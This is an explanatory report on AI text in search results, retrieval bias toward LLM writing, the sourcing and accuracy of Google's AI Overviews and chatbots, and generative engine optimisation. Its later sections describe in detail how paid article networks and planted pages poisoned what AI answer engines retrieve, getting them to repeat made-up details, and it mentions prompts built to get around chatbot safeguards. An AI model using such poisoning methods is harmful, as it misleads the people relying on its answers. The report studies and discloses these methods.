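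Having many poor pages on the web does little harm if search engines don't show them. To find out whether they do, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, using titles from the advice site wikiHow. Of the sites in the top 20 results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI text. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 44% of the questions.

Whether that counts as good filtering depends on the comparison. Among sites first archived in the first half of 2025, 25% were mostly AI text, so Bing seems to have kept many of them out. Among all the sites the researchers sampled from 2020 to 2026, the figure was 7.3%, so Bing seems to have shown nearly twice as many AI sites as chance would predict. The ranks show more clearly that Bing barely demoted AI sites once they were in the results, since the typical AI site appeared in 12th place and the typical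 human one in 11th.

Google's results may contain a smaller share of AI writing than the web as a whole. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* puts the AI share at 14% of the articles ranking in Google and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, far below the 50% that Graphite found among new articles. The AI articles in Google also tended to rank lower than human ones. Part of the gap may reflect age, because many articles in search results are older than ChatGPT. Researchers told Axios for *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) that today's tools can't give a definitive count.

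Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found a similar figure for AI answer engines. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, which flagged about 16% of them as AI-generated. Estimates of the AI-generated share of what people are shown therefore range from about 14% to 18%, although one team counted sites and the others counted articles or pages.

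### Whether retrieval systems prefer AI text

Search engines could make the problem worse if their software favours AI writing. Many retrieval systems now use a neural retriever, a model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers best match the query's. Earlier researchers had a language model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then mixed the two versions. The retrievers tended to rank the AI version higher, which the researchers called source bias.

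Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test and got the same result. But all four retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of real queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. When they tested retrievers that had not yet had this training, they found no consistent preference. One of these, Contriever, was tested on how well it put the right passage at the top of a set of scientific abstracts, and scored 27.7 for human text and 22.7 for AI text. After training on MS MARCO, it scored 24.0 for human text and 31.0 for AI text.

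In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. Retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels preferred AI text almost every time, and the others gave mixed results. Their explanation is that passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, so a retriever can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, and AI text is very fluent. This seems to be only part of the cause, because they found a very weak link between a passage's predictability and its score. Xion and Nejdl also tested predictability as an explanation and found little support for it.

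*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that the older method of matching keywords does not consistently favour AI text. Commercial search engines combine both methods with links, clicks and spam filters, which may explain why AI sites have no advantage in Bing's rankings. They may have one when a search engine picks sources for a written answer. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Kakimov and colleagues, who found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for each page's ranking.

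If a search engine's preference for AI text comes from training, the search company is responsible for fixing it. Huang and colleagues reduced this preference by choosing more balanced training examples and by removing part of the numbers that a trained retriever assigns to each passage. If an engine has this bias, AI text could fill its results faster than it fills the web.

### How cheap pages make money

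The owner of a mass-produced site often starts with an old domain, because other sites may still link to it. Of the AI-dominated sites that He and Govindan found in Bing's results, two-thirds had an archived page from before 2023. One of them, CGS.org, once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted blog posts on topics ranging from weather to tattoos. After acquiring the domain, the owner chooses a subject, has a language model write a page for every query people might type, and adds ads or affiliate links.

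Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone publishes 10,000 AI-written headphone reviews at 5 cents each, or $500 in total. If only 1% of them rank well enough to get 100 visits a month, and ads bring in $10 per thousand visits, the site earns $100 a month and recovers its costs in five months. Someone who spends $5,000 testing headphones for each page can't afford to have 99% of those pages fail.

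He and Govindan traced 18 such sites to a single advertising account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The 18 sites had more than 290,000 posts in total. Across the web, 3.1% of AI-dominated sites asked for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, so most AI-dominated sites probably depend on people who visit once.

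A large publisher can use a different method, because it already has a domain that ranks well. HouseFresh (2024), a small site that reviews air purifiers, describes how Forbes did this with pet insurance. Forbes Advisor, a commercial section of the Forbes site, published thousands of articles about cats and dogs, including collections of statistics that other sites would link to. HouseFresh argues that this built the section's standing as a source on pets and helped its insurance pages, which carry affiliate links, rank. HouseFresh estimates that the section had 1.1 million visitors a month.

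Some publishers let an outside company supply the pages. Sports Illustrated ran product reviews from AdVon Commerce, and reporters alleged that AI had written them under fake author names. The magazine's owner replied that AdVon had assured it that people wrote and edited all the reviews. Gannett, which owns USA Today, said that similar articles came from a deal with a marketing firm "to generate paid search-engine traffic". Readers see a familiar publication's name on a review that its newsroom may have had no part in.

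### HouseFresh and the large publishers

HouseFresh, a site that reviews air purifiers, says it buys them with its own money and spends weeks testing them. Owen (2024), of Harvard's Nieman Journalism Lab, reports that the site uses incense sticks in its tests, carries no ads and earns its income from affiliate links. In February 2024, HouseFresh accused well-known magazines of outranking it with recommendations for products they had not properly tested.

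HouseFresh then lost most of its Google traffic, a loss that Search Engine Land's *Small review site lost 91% of its Google traffic* links to the ranking update Google released that March. By HouseFresh's own count, its visitors from Google fell from 4,000 a day in October 2023 to 200. Its guide to the best budget air purifiers had been in second place since May 2023 but was now far down the page, below ads, advice from 2016 on the question-and-answer site Quora, and general lists from large publishers, some of which recommended machines that cost more than $1,000. HouseFresh also counted 64 Google Shopping product listings on the page.

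HouseFresh also made a more serious allegation. It said a former employee of Dotdash Meredith, a large magazine publisher, had told it about a strategy called "keyword swarming", in which the publisher would find a small site that ranked well for a valuable search and push it down by publishing about ten articles on the same topic. The claim comes from one anonymous person. Good commissions alone could also explain why several magazines with the same owner cover air purifiers.

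The HouseFresh case shows a change in ranking, although it is often cited as evidence that the web has got worse. The guide was still online, and the site says it kept the guide updated, so a search engine could have returned it. But ranking can damage the supply of pages later, because a site that earns a 3% commission on sales can't keep buying and testing air purifiers for 200 visitors a day.

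### Google's 2024 spam policies and the European inquiry

In March 2024, Google announced rules against both of these ways of making money. It banned mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI write them, and reusing expired domains for the same purpose. It also banned "site reputation abuse", which SEO practitioners call "parasite SEO", in which a site hosts another company's pages so that they benefit from its ranking. Google gave publishers until 5 May to comply with this last rule. Forbes reportedly removed its coupon section from Google's index before the deadline.

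HouseFresh pointed out that the rule applied only to pages from outside companies, so a newspaper could still have its own staff write dozens of product lists a month on subjects it had never covered. It also noted that Google's penalties that March hit many sites full of AI text but no large media sites.

In April 2024, Google said that its ranking update and the new policies had reduced "low-quality, unoriginal content" in its results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected. It did not publish the data behind the figure, so outsiders can't check which queries it covers or what counted as low quality. In the closest independent measurement, Robertson and colleagues' repeated searches, the share of queries with a clearly unreliable page of results fell by only about an eighth between March and September 2024. Their scores rate whole sites, so they would miss low-quality pages published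 on a respected site to take advantage of its reputation.

Google widened its rule on site reputation in November 2024. European publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are a normal way to pay for journalism, and that a penalty could remove them from search almost overnight. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission opened an inquiry on 12 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a law that limits how the largest online platforms can treat other businesses. Google risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

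Google called the inquiry misguided but changed its practice. Since 30 August 2026, it has not applied penalties imposed by human reviewers under this rule to results shown to users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. A page can now appear in results in Berlin but not in Boston (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*). The pages may not regain their old rankings, because Google has replaced the penalties with a system that can rank a section separately from the rest of its site, according to Montti (2026, *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy*).

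The European Commission welcomed the change, said that it complied with the law and promised to monitor it, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026). This inquiry is separate from *Case DMA.100193* (2026), in which the Commission ruled in July that Google treats its own shopping, flight and hotel services too favourably.

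Researchers could also use the split to test whether European users now get more borrowed-reputation pages, by running the same product searches from Berlin and Boston. The web is the same in both places, so a new difference would come from Google's choices, as long as the researchers allowed for local shops and languages.

### Good pages that archives can't see

Good material may also have moved to places these studies don't cover. A person who would have written a careful headphone review on a blog in 2010 might now film it for YouTube, post it on a forum or share it in a private group chat. Archive studies analyse written text, so they miss what people say in videos. Pew Research Center warns that Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites that require a login or payment. If careful reviewers left the open web and people who copy reviews stayed, the share of archived pages written by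 AI would rise even if the total amount of good advice did not change.

If advice has moved to public forums or YouTube, Google can still send people there, so a failure to do so would be a ranking problem. But no search engine can retrieve reviews in private groups, so every engine's results get worse when reviewers move there. AI answer engines may lose access to more than readers do, because reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, according to research that Allaham and Diakopoulos cite.

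None of the archive studies measures how much writing has moved elsewhere. Researchers could find out by sampling people who reviewed headphones on blogs ten years ago and checking where, if anywhere, they publish now.

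## How accurate, well sourced and useful AI answers are now

Even when good pages exist, an AI answer engine can pick poor ones or misreport what they contain. Suppose someone asks whether a pair of headphones has noise cancelling, and the engine answers "yes" and links to a review. The answer may be true even though the review never mentions noise cancelling. Or the review may mention it but come from a site that copies other people's reviews. And the searcher may have wanted to know whether the noise cancelling is any good. So truth, support, source quality and usefulness need separate tests. Most recent tests examine Google's AI Overviews.

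### Checking an answer claim by claim

An unsupported claim is a statement in an AI answer that the cited pages do not back, whether or not it is true. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang made an early measurement of how well citations support AI answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) measured this on a large scale in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they ran each day's trending Google queries, 55,393 in total. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

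The researchers then had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into separate claims. For example, one sentence in an Overview gave the dates, city and two venues of the 2026 draft, where American football teams pick new players. The model split it into one claim about the dates and city and another about the venues. The whole Overview produced 13 claims. The model also replaced pronouns with names so that each claim made sense on its own, and left out opinions and advice.

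The researchers then gave the model the claims and the text of the pages that the Overview cited. The model assigned each claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
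| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Most of these claims were missing from the cited pages. For example, one Overview listed AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella music festival, but none of its sources mentioned that ticket site. Direct contradictions were rarer. In one case, an Overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

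Two people checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 98. They also read 100 Overviews and found that the first step had missed 273 facts, about one in six. Nobody knows how well the cited pages support those facts.

Other errors make the 11.0% too high. For weather queries, the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them, so correct temperatures looked unsupported. The researchers also did not download pages from social media and video sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That figure is too low, because it treats as supported even claims that another cited page contradicts. If those pages supported only the claims that the downloaded pages omitted, the rate would be about 6.7%.

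The unsupported claims were unevenly spread. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the Overviews and fewer than half the claims in 2.7%. The sample is far from typical, since about half the queries were about sports. Only 23 of the Overviews were about shopping, so the audit is poor evidence about searches like "best headphones".

### Why other audits find far more unsupported claims

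For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by doctors. The researchers estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation (margin of error 45.3% to 68.6%), whereas Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of the claims in Overviews about health. Google gave no source for 20.8% of all factual statements.

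The harder health questions in the second audit can explain only a little of the gap. Half of them were longer than 30 words, whereas trending searches are usually short. But before Agnoli and colleagues corrected for errors in their software, the support rate was 52.2% even for the simplest group of questions, compared with 46.3% for the most complex.

The studies' different counting rules probably matter more. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the Overview backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages Google attached to it. Xu and colleagues also left out advice, which makes up much of a health answer. One Overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages gave. Agnoli and colleagues counted it as unsupported, but Xu and colleagues would have excluded it before checking.

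The lower rate is better for judging how far Overviews stray from their sources as a whole, while the higher rate is closer to the experience of someone who reads a worrying sentence about a medicine, clicks the link beside it and looks for the same advice.

A third estimate falls between them. In a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times, the sources supported 67% of claims (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Oumi checked each claim only against the passages that Google's links highlight, so a claim counted as unsupported if the supporting sentence was in the next paragraph.

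Agnoli and colleagues found that 9.4% of the Overviews they collected cited no sources, leaving readers nothing to check. The share was 17.6% for questions they classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Unusually long questions account for part of these results. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, 5.8% of Overviews lacked sources, and the high-risk questions stood out less.

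### Whether the cited sites are any good

Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, using a scale that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the sites on the first page of ordinary results.

Most of AI Overviews' apparent advantage seems to come from citing less social media. Unvetted posts and videos made up 14% of the Overviews' links and 41% of the first-page links. When the researchers kept only the sites that also appear in a separate rating of news sites, the gap on their own scale shrank from 0.12 to 0.005. The separate rating, which is based on how news sites link to one another, showed no significant difference.

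Agnoli and colleagues compared the Overviews' sources with only the top five results for each health question, and the ordinary results did better on four of six measures. Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more pages from hospitals and governments, such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. The differences were small. The measures mostly record whether a page names its author, dates its text, lists its references and discloses its funding, so an inaccurate page can still score well.

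Few people read past the top five search results, so those are the fairer comparison for someone deciding whether to trust an AI Overview. By that measure, AI Overviews about health draw on slightly worse sources than ordinary search. The sources also often differ, since only 44.4% of the top five results for the health questions were among the pages the Overview cited.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an Overview's sources had little to do with how well those sources supported its claims. An answer that links to famous newspapers may still make claims that appear in none of them, so a reader who sees only the names of the sources learns little about whether the summary matches them.

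### How often the answers are true

Testers can measure the accuracy of AI answers only on questions whose correct answers they already know. Published error rates vary widely, probably because testers choose different questions.

Oumi tested AI Overviews with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions, each with one known answer. According to Webb, about 91% of the Overviews Oumi assessed in early 2026 contained the right answer, but only 39% were right and also had every claim backed by the highlighted passages. The 91% figure covers only the fact the question asked for, so an Overview could get that right and be wrong about something else.

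Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when an older version of Google's Gemini model wrote the Overviews. On the 158 questions it could compare, the share of right answers rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight questions. But the share that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Answers can therefore become more accurate but less well supported when a company changes its model, and a test that measured only accuracy or only support would have been misleading.

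Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. It objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Wrong answers in the benchmark can explain only part of the 9% error rate, since Gemini models' scores on a version Google has corrected are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. The second objection is stronger, because few people search for obscure trivia and the Overviews might do better or worse on everyday questions.

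Health questions rarely have a one-word answer, so Agnoli and colleagues graded the Overviews against the doctors' criteria. Under typical criteria, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or loses 8 for recommending a double dose of a blood thinner after a missed one. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to decide whether each answer met each criterion. In a check on 3,000 examples, the model agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with one another.

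The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and 89% of the points they lost were for leaving information out rather than for saying something false. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. But when doctors had named a specific false or dangerous claim to watch for, 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. In one case, the doctors warned against advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A general check can easily miss such an error because the grader has to know what to look for.

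The Overviews did well on the most urgent questions. When a question called for emergency care, 94.9% of them recommended care with the right urgency.

An Overview's accuracy did not depend on whether the cited pages supported its statements, and Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with them. The Gemini model may draw mostly on medical information from its training and rely little on the pages it retrieves. It may also write the answer first and then attach links that roughly match. Or the pages may be out of date, so sticking to them doesn't help. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by having the same model answer each question with and without the retrieved pages.

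New low-quality web pages can harm an answer engine's answers as soon as they rank well, if the engine relies on the pages it retrieves. The harm will come more slowly, as those pages enter the training data, if the engine relies mainly on what its model learned in training.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* compares AI Overviews with featured snippets, which are passages quoted from one web page that Google sometimes shows on the same results page. The researchers compared the two for 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care and found troubling inconsistencies. This method needs no list of right answers, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. However, it can't show which one is wrong, and it misses any mistake that both answers share.

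### News and deliberate falsehoods

News questions are a different kind of test because the facts may be newer than the model's training data. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, followed up an earlier BBC test with *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

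The EBU found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, but that figure includes both accuracy and sourcing problems. The EBU reported major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, in 20% of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters found some improvement since the BBC's test earlier in 2025, but the two rounds differed too much to compare directly.

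Broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because AI assistants compete with them for audiences, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to act. But broadcasters are also better placed than most people to notice when an assistant misreports the news. The test is more than a year old, and AI companies have since replaced the models behind these assistants.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, runs a harsher test. It asks major chatbots about ten false claims that are spreading online. It uses three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Dataconomy, 2025). NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the January figure at just over 28%.

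These are failure rates for questions designed to cause failure, so they don't mean that a third of ordinary answers are false. The increase in 2025 is hard to interpret. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), AI companies had made their chatbots decline fewer questions and had given them access to the web. Refusing to answer prevents a chatbot from correcting a falsehood as well as from repeating it, so some of the rise may be a side effect of making chatbots more useful. The result also depends a lot on which claims NewsGuard picks, because each round has only ten.

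Unlike these tests, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares AI answers with ordinary search results. In July 2026, NPR, an American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested the chatbots on 15 falsehoods spread by or for the governments of Russia, China and Iran. They asked two questions about each falsehood, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview pointed out that the question's premise was false.

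On average, the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. NPR found that chatbots left it unchallenged less often than the links on a search results page did, while the AI summaries on results pages left it unchallenged more often. Among the summaries, Google's corrected most of the falsehoods, Bing's failed to correct most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

NPR's rule was lenient toward ordinary search. A page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with one good link passed, even if a searcher might have clicked a bad link above it. This makes the chatbots' better result more impressive.

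The scores don't capture some differences between answers. When NPR asked about a story that a French magazine had supposedly published, Meta AI treated the fake report as real and didn't express doubt until the sixth paragraph of its answer. Anyone who stopped reading before then would have been misinformed.

Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Google is right that thirty questions about propaganda do not represent everyday use. But the test covers a situation where search results can also be poor, because a new falsehood often spreads before anyone publishes a correction.

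### Whether AI Overviews help the people who search

People could still find a summary that saves them time useful, even if a few of its claims are wrong. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this with a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited Americans who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In January and February 2026, 1,065 of them used a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks.

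The extension left Google unchanged for one group. For a second group, it hid the AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent every search by a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational interface. Few participants worked out what the study was about. Because assignment was random, a difference in behaviour between the first two groups should come from the Overviews and not from the kind of people or queries involved.

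*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, revised in June 2026, reports that when an Overview appeared, it reduced clicks on organic results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches with no click by 34.5%. In the April draft, the effect was concentrated on pages with the Overview at the top, and the first three results lost the most clicks. The two groups clicked about equally often on queries that did not bring up an Overview, which is good evidence that the extension did not change how people searched.

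Overviews had no measurable effect on ad clicks or on how often people searched. Google's revenue from these users therefore probably changed little, while other websites lost visitors. Studies without random assignment can give different results. PPC Land reports that the marketing agency Seer Interactive saw the share of searchers clicking on ads fall from 19.7% to 6.3% across 3,119 informational queries. But queries that bring up Overviews may differ from others in ways that also affect ad clicks, a problem the experiment avoids through random assignment.

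### Google's reply about the remaining clicks

Google argues that clicks from pages with AI Overviews are worth more because those visitors spend more time on the sites they reach. This is plausible, since people who only want a quick fact can get it from the summary, and those who still click should want to read more.

Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this. Among people who clicked, those who saw Overviews stayed on websites about as long as those who did not, and were about as likely to leave immediately. The links inside the Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks, so they did little to replace the lost visits.

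Google's head of search, Liz Reid, had earlier complained that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", according to Digiday. The experiment shows that participants made fewer visits to websites than they would have without Overviews. It can't settle the dispute over total traffic, which also depends on whether AI features attract new users or new kinds of searches over months and years. Google has the data on total traffic and could publish it.

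### What two weeks without Overviews can show

At the end of the experiment, people with AI Overviews did not report measurably better search results or easier access to information than people without them. Google has said that people who use Overviews are more satisfied, but its comparison, unlike the experiment, depends on who chooses to use the feature.

Overviews may still have helped people, even though the study measured no gain over two weeks. In the April draft, they appeared for about 42% of searches, and saving ten seconds on some of those might never affect someone's overall opinion of Google. The participants also searched on desktop computers, and a summary may help more on a phone, where opening several pages is a nuisance. People may also need months to learn which questions a summary answers well.

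Their behaviour suggests that many of them benefited from the Overviews. They visited fewer websites without searching more often, as people would if the summary had answered their question. A satisfaction survey would not show this benefit if they had expected to find the answer anyway.

The results for AI Mode are harder to use because many people in that group dropped out, and many others installed extensions to get around the redirection. Those who stayed clicked through to websites much less than the control group, but they were probably the ones who liked AI Mode most. The dropouts show that many people did not want AI Mode for every search. Someone who types the name of their bank, for example, usually wants its website. Those people might still have chosen AI Mode for some questions if the extension had let them.

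A satisfaction survey can also miss harm. Someone who read and believed a false claim about a medicine in an AI Overview would have had no reason to give Google a lower rating.

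## What marketing and lost traffic do to the pages AI answers draw on

An AI answer can match its sources perfectly and still mislead people if someone with a product to sell wrote those sources. AI answers may also change which pages exist, because a site that loses visitors to them has less money to spend on new pages. Marketing can take only days to change what an engine retrieves, while lost income would take longer.

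### Getting into the set of retrieved pages

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means producing or placing content so that AI answer engines cite or repeat it. A headphone seller using ordinary SEO needs a page near the top of the results, whereas with GEO the page only has to be among those that the engine retrieves for its language model to read. Position still matters, since models favour the pages they receive first, but the searcher doesn't have to choose the page or even see it.

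Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, splits the chance that an engine cites a page into three parts:

P(cited) = P(engine searches the web) × P(it retrieves the page, if it searches) × P(it cites the page, if retrieved)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these three probabilities are 80%, 5% and 50%. The engine then cites the page in 2% of answers. Better wording that raises the last figure to 70% would increase that share to 2.8%. Moving the original text instead to a site that the engine retrieves 20% of the time would increase it to 8%.

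This is why marketers often publish on other people's sites. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that only 2.9% of the citations in its sample of AI answers led to the tracked brand's own website. Ranked lists, such as "best CRM tools", made up 35.7% of the citations to articles and similar content.

Anyone can publish on many of the sites that AI answer engines cite most. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten Chinese and Western engines. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of each engine's ten most cited sites. An article there benefits from the site's reputation even though no editor has approved it. This lets marketers use the reputation of a site they don't own, whereas Forbes used its own to rank pages about pet insurance.

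### GEOHunter and a network of paid articles

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, traced a business that places such articles on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. They invented a company, paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about it, and started their search from the accounts that posted them. Their software, GEOHunter, picked out the names of likely clients from those accounts' other articles and searched the platforms for more accounts promoting the same names. It added an active account if that account promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. It then repeated the process with the new accounts.

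The researchers found 3,755 accounts, analysed 1,985 of them, and classed 466,357 articles from those accounts as paid promotion, mostly for ordinary things such as cosmetics, bicycles and exam courses. Ranked lists that put the client first grew from 16% of the promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The typical Bilibili account had nine followers, so the articles had to reach people through search engines and AI answers.

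Only the two articles that the team ordered are certainly paid, and the team inferred that the rest were. When a person checked 72 accounts, GEOHunter had accepted 60 of the 65 that belonged to the network, but also five of the seven that did not. The timing of the posts is stronger evidence of coordination. One pair of accounts on different platforms published the same 737 titles, 99% of them within an hour of each other.

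In October 2026 the team asked nine AI answer engines the kinds of question that the articles targeted, such as which road bike brands are best. The team could retrieve 1,580 of the pages the engines cited, and network accounts had written 4.5% of these. Including likely copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and including every page that names a client raises it to 20%, though some of those pages are genuine coverage. About four-fifths of the pages in the 4.5% came from Wenxin, an engine owned by Baidu, which also owns Baijiahao. ChatGPT cited no pages by network accounts.

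The articles' effect on what the answers recommended is harder to establish. In a second test, of 14 clients with long campaigns, eight engines named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. Nobody knows how often the engines would have named the clients without the articles. Clients that published more were not named more often. The questions came from the network's own titles, so the figures don't apply to ordinary shopping questions.

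In one case, network accounts published 1,185 articles naming a client, a bicycle maker, and many of the articles called it the "king" above four "queens". Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The test Xu and colleagues used on AI Overviews would mark Wenxin's claim as fully supported, because the cited pages state it.

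### From the first GEO tactics to tests on live engines

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in a paper first released in November 2023. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer 10,000 queries, using the top five Google results for each. Then they changed one of the five pages and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations raised a page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a gain of about 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered its share.

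Marketers used this to promise 40% more visibility. But the model had already been given the page, so the experiment tested only the last term of the formula. The shares also add up to 100%, so a page can gain only if others lose. When the researchers added references to a page, the fifth result's share rose by 115% and the first result's fell by 30%.

Later tests were less encouraging. Martinez describes C-SEO Bench, a 2025 test in which only three of 54 combinations of tactic and subject gave a significant improvement, and gains shrank as more competitors used the same tactic. SAGEO Arena, from 2026, restored the search step, with a researcher-built engine choosing from 171,003 documents. Rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to rank in the top 20 and 6% less likely to be cited. Text that suits a language model can evidently be harder for a search system to match to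 the query.

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five tactics on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They created web pages for 80 invented brands, with six versions of each brand's product. The versions had identical specifications, and their prices differed by a fraction of a per cent. One version had a plain description and reviews, and the text of each of the other five used a different tactic. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

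| Version | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, which revises text in response to rankings | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Added statistics | 10.0% | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Plain text | 2.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

Adding statistics, one of the original 2023 tactics, rarely won, but on average it ranked above the plain text, so it may help a seller whose rivals do nothing. It also encouraged made-up numbers. A checking program flagged all 80 descriptions that used the tactic for numbers the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention".

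There are reasons to be cautious about CORE's success. Three of the researchers had helped to create it, and they had tuned its text partly on ChatGPT's rankings. The results also depended heavily on the order of the links. With equal prices, CORE came first on Gemini for 82.5% of brands when the team shuffled the links, but for only 23.8% and 28.8% in two fixed orders. The engines were also given the addresses of the pages, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have found the pages on their own.

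### How often engines repeated planted pages

Liu and colleagues tested whether answer engines would find new pages. In April 2026 they published 27 articles about an invented concept, an invented product and a slanted opinion on an existing subject. Each article contained made-up details the team could later recognise. Over the next week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a made-up detail. Eight of the ten engines cited the articles about the invented concept.

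The next table counts answers only from the day an engine first cited an article on the topic. It leaves out engines that never cited one, which makes the rates higher.

| Topic | Answers that cited a planted article | Answers that repeated a made-up detail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 19% | 4% |

No other pages covered the invented concept, so an engine that found the planted articles had nothing to compare them with. The product had to compete with real ones, and the opinion had to compete with years of earlier writing. In a second round with ten more invented topics, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a planted article and 28.8% repeated a made-up detail. The researchers did not measure whether people would believe the answers, some of which may have expressed doubt.

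The team took down all its articles after 11 days, but some engines were still citing them four days later. The team also paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. The vendor published 13 posts within half an hour, and an hour later the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one and repeated its made-up terms. One purchase can't show how often such services succeed, but at $14 a buyer could afford many failed attempts.

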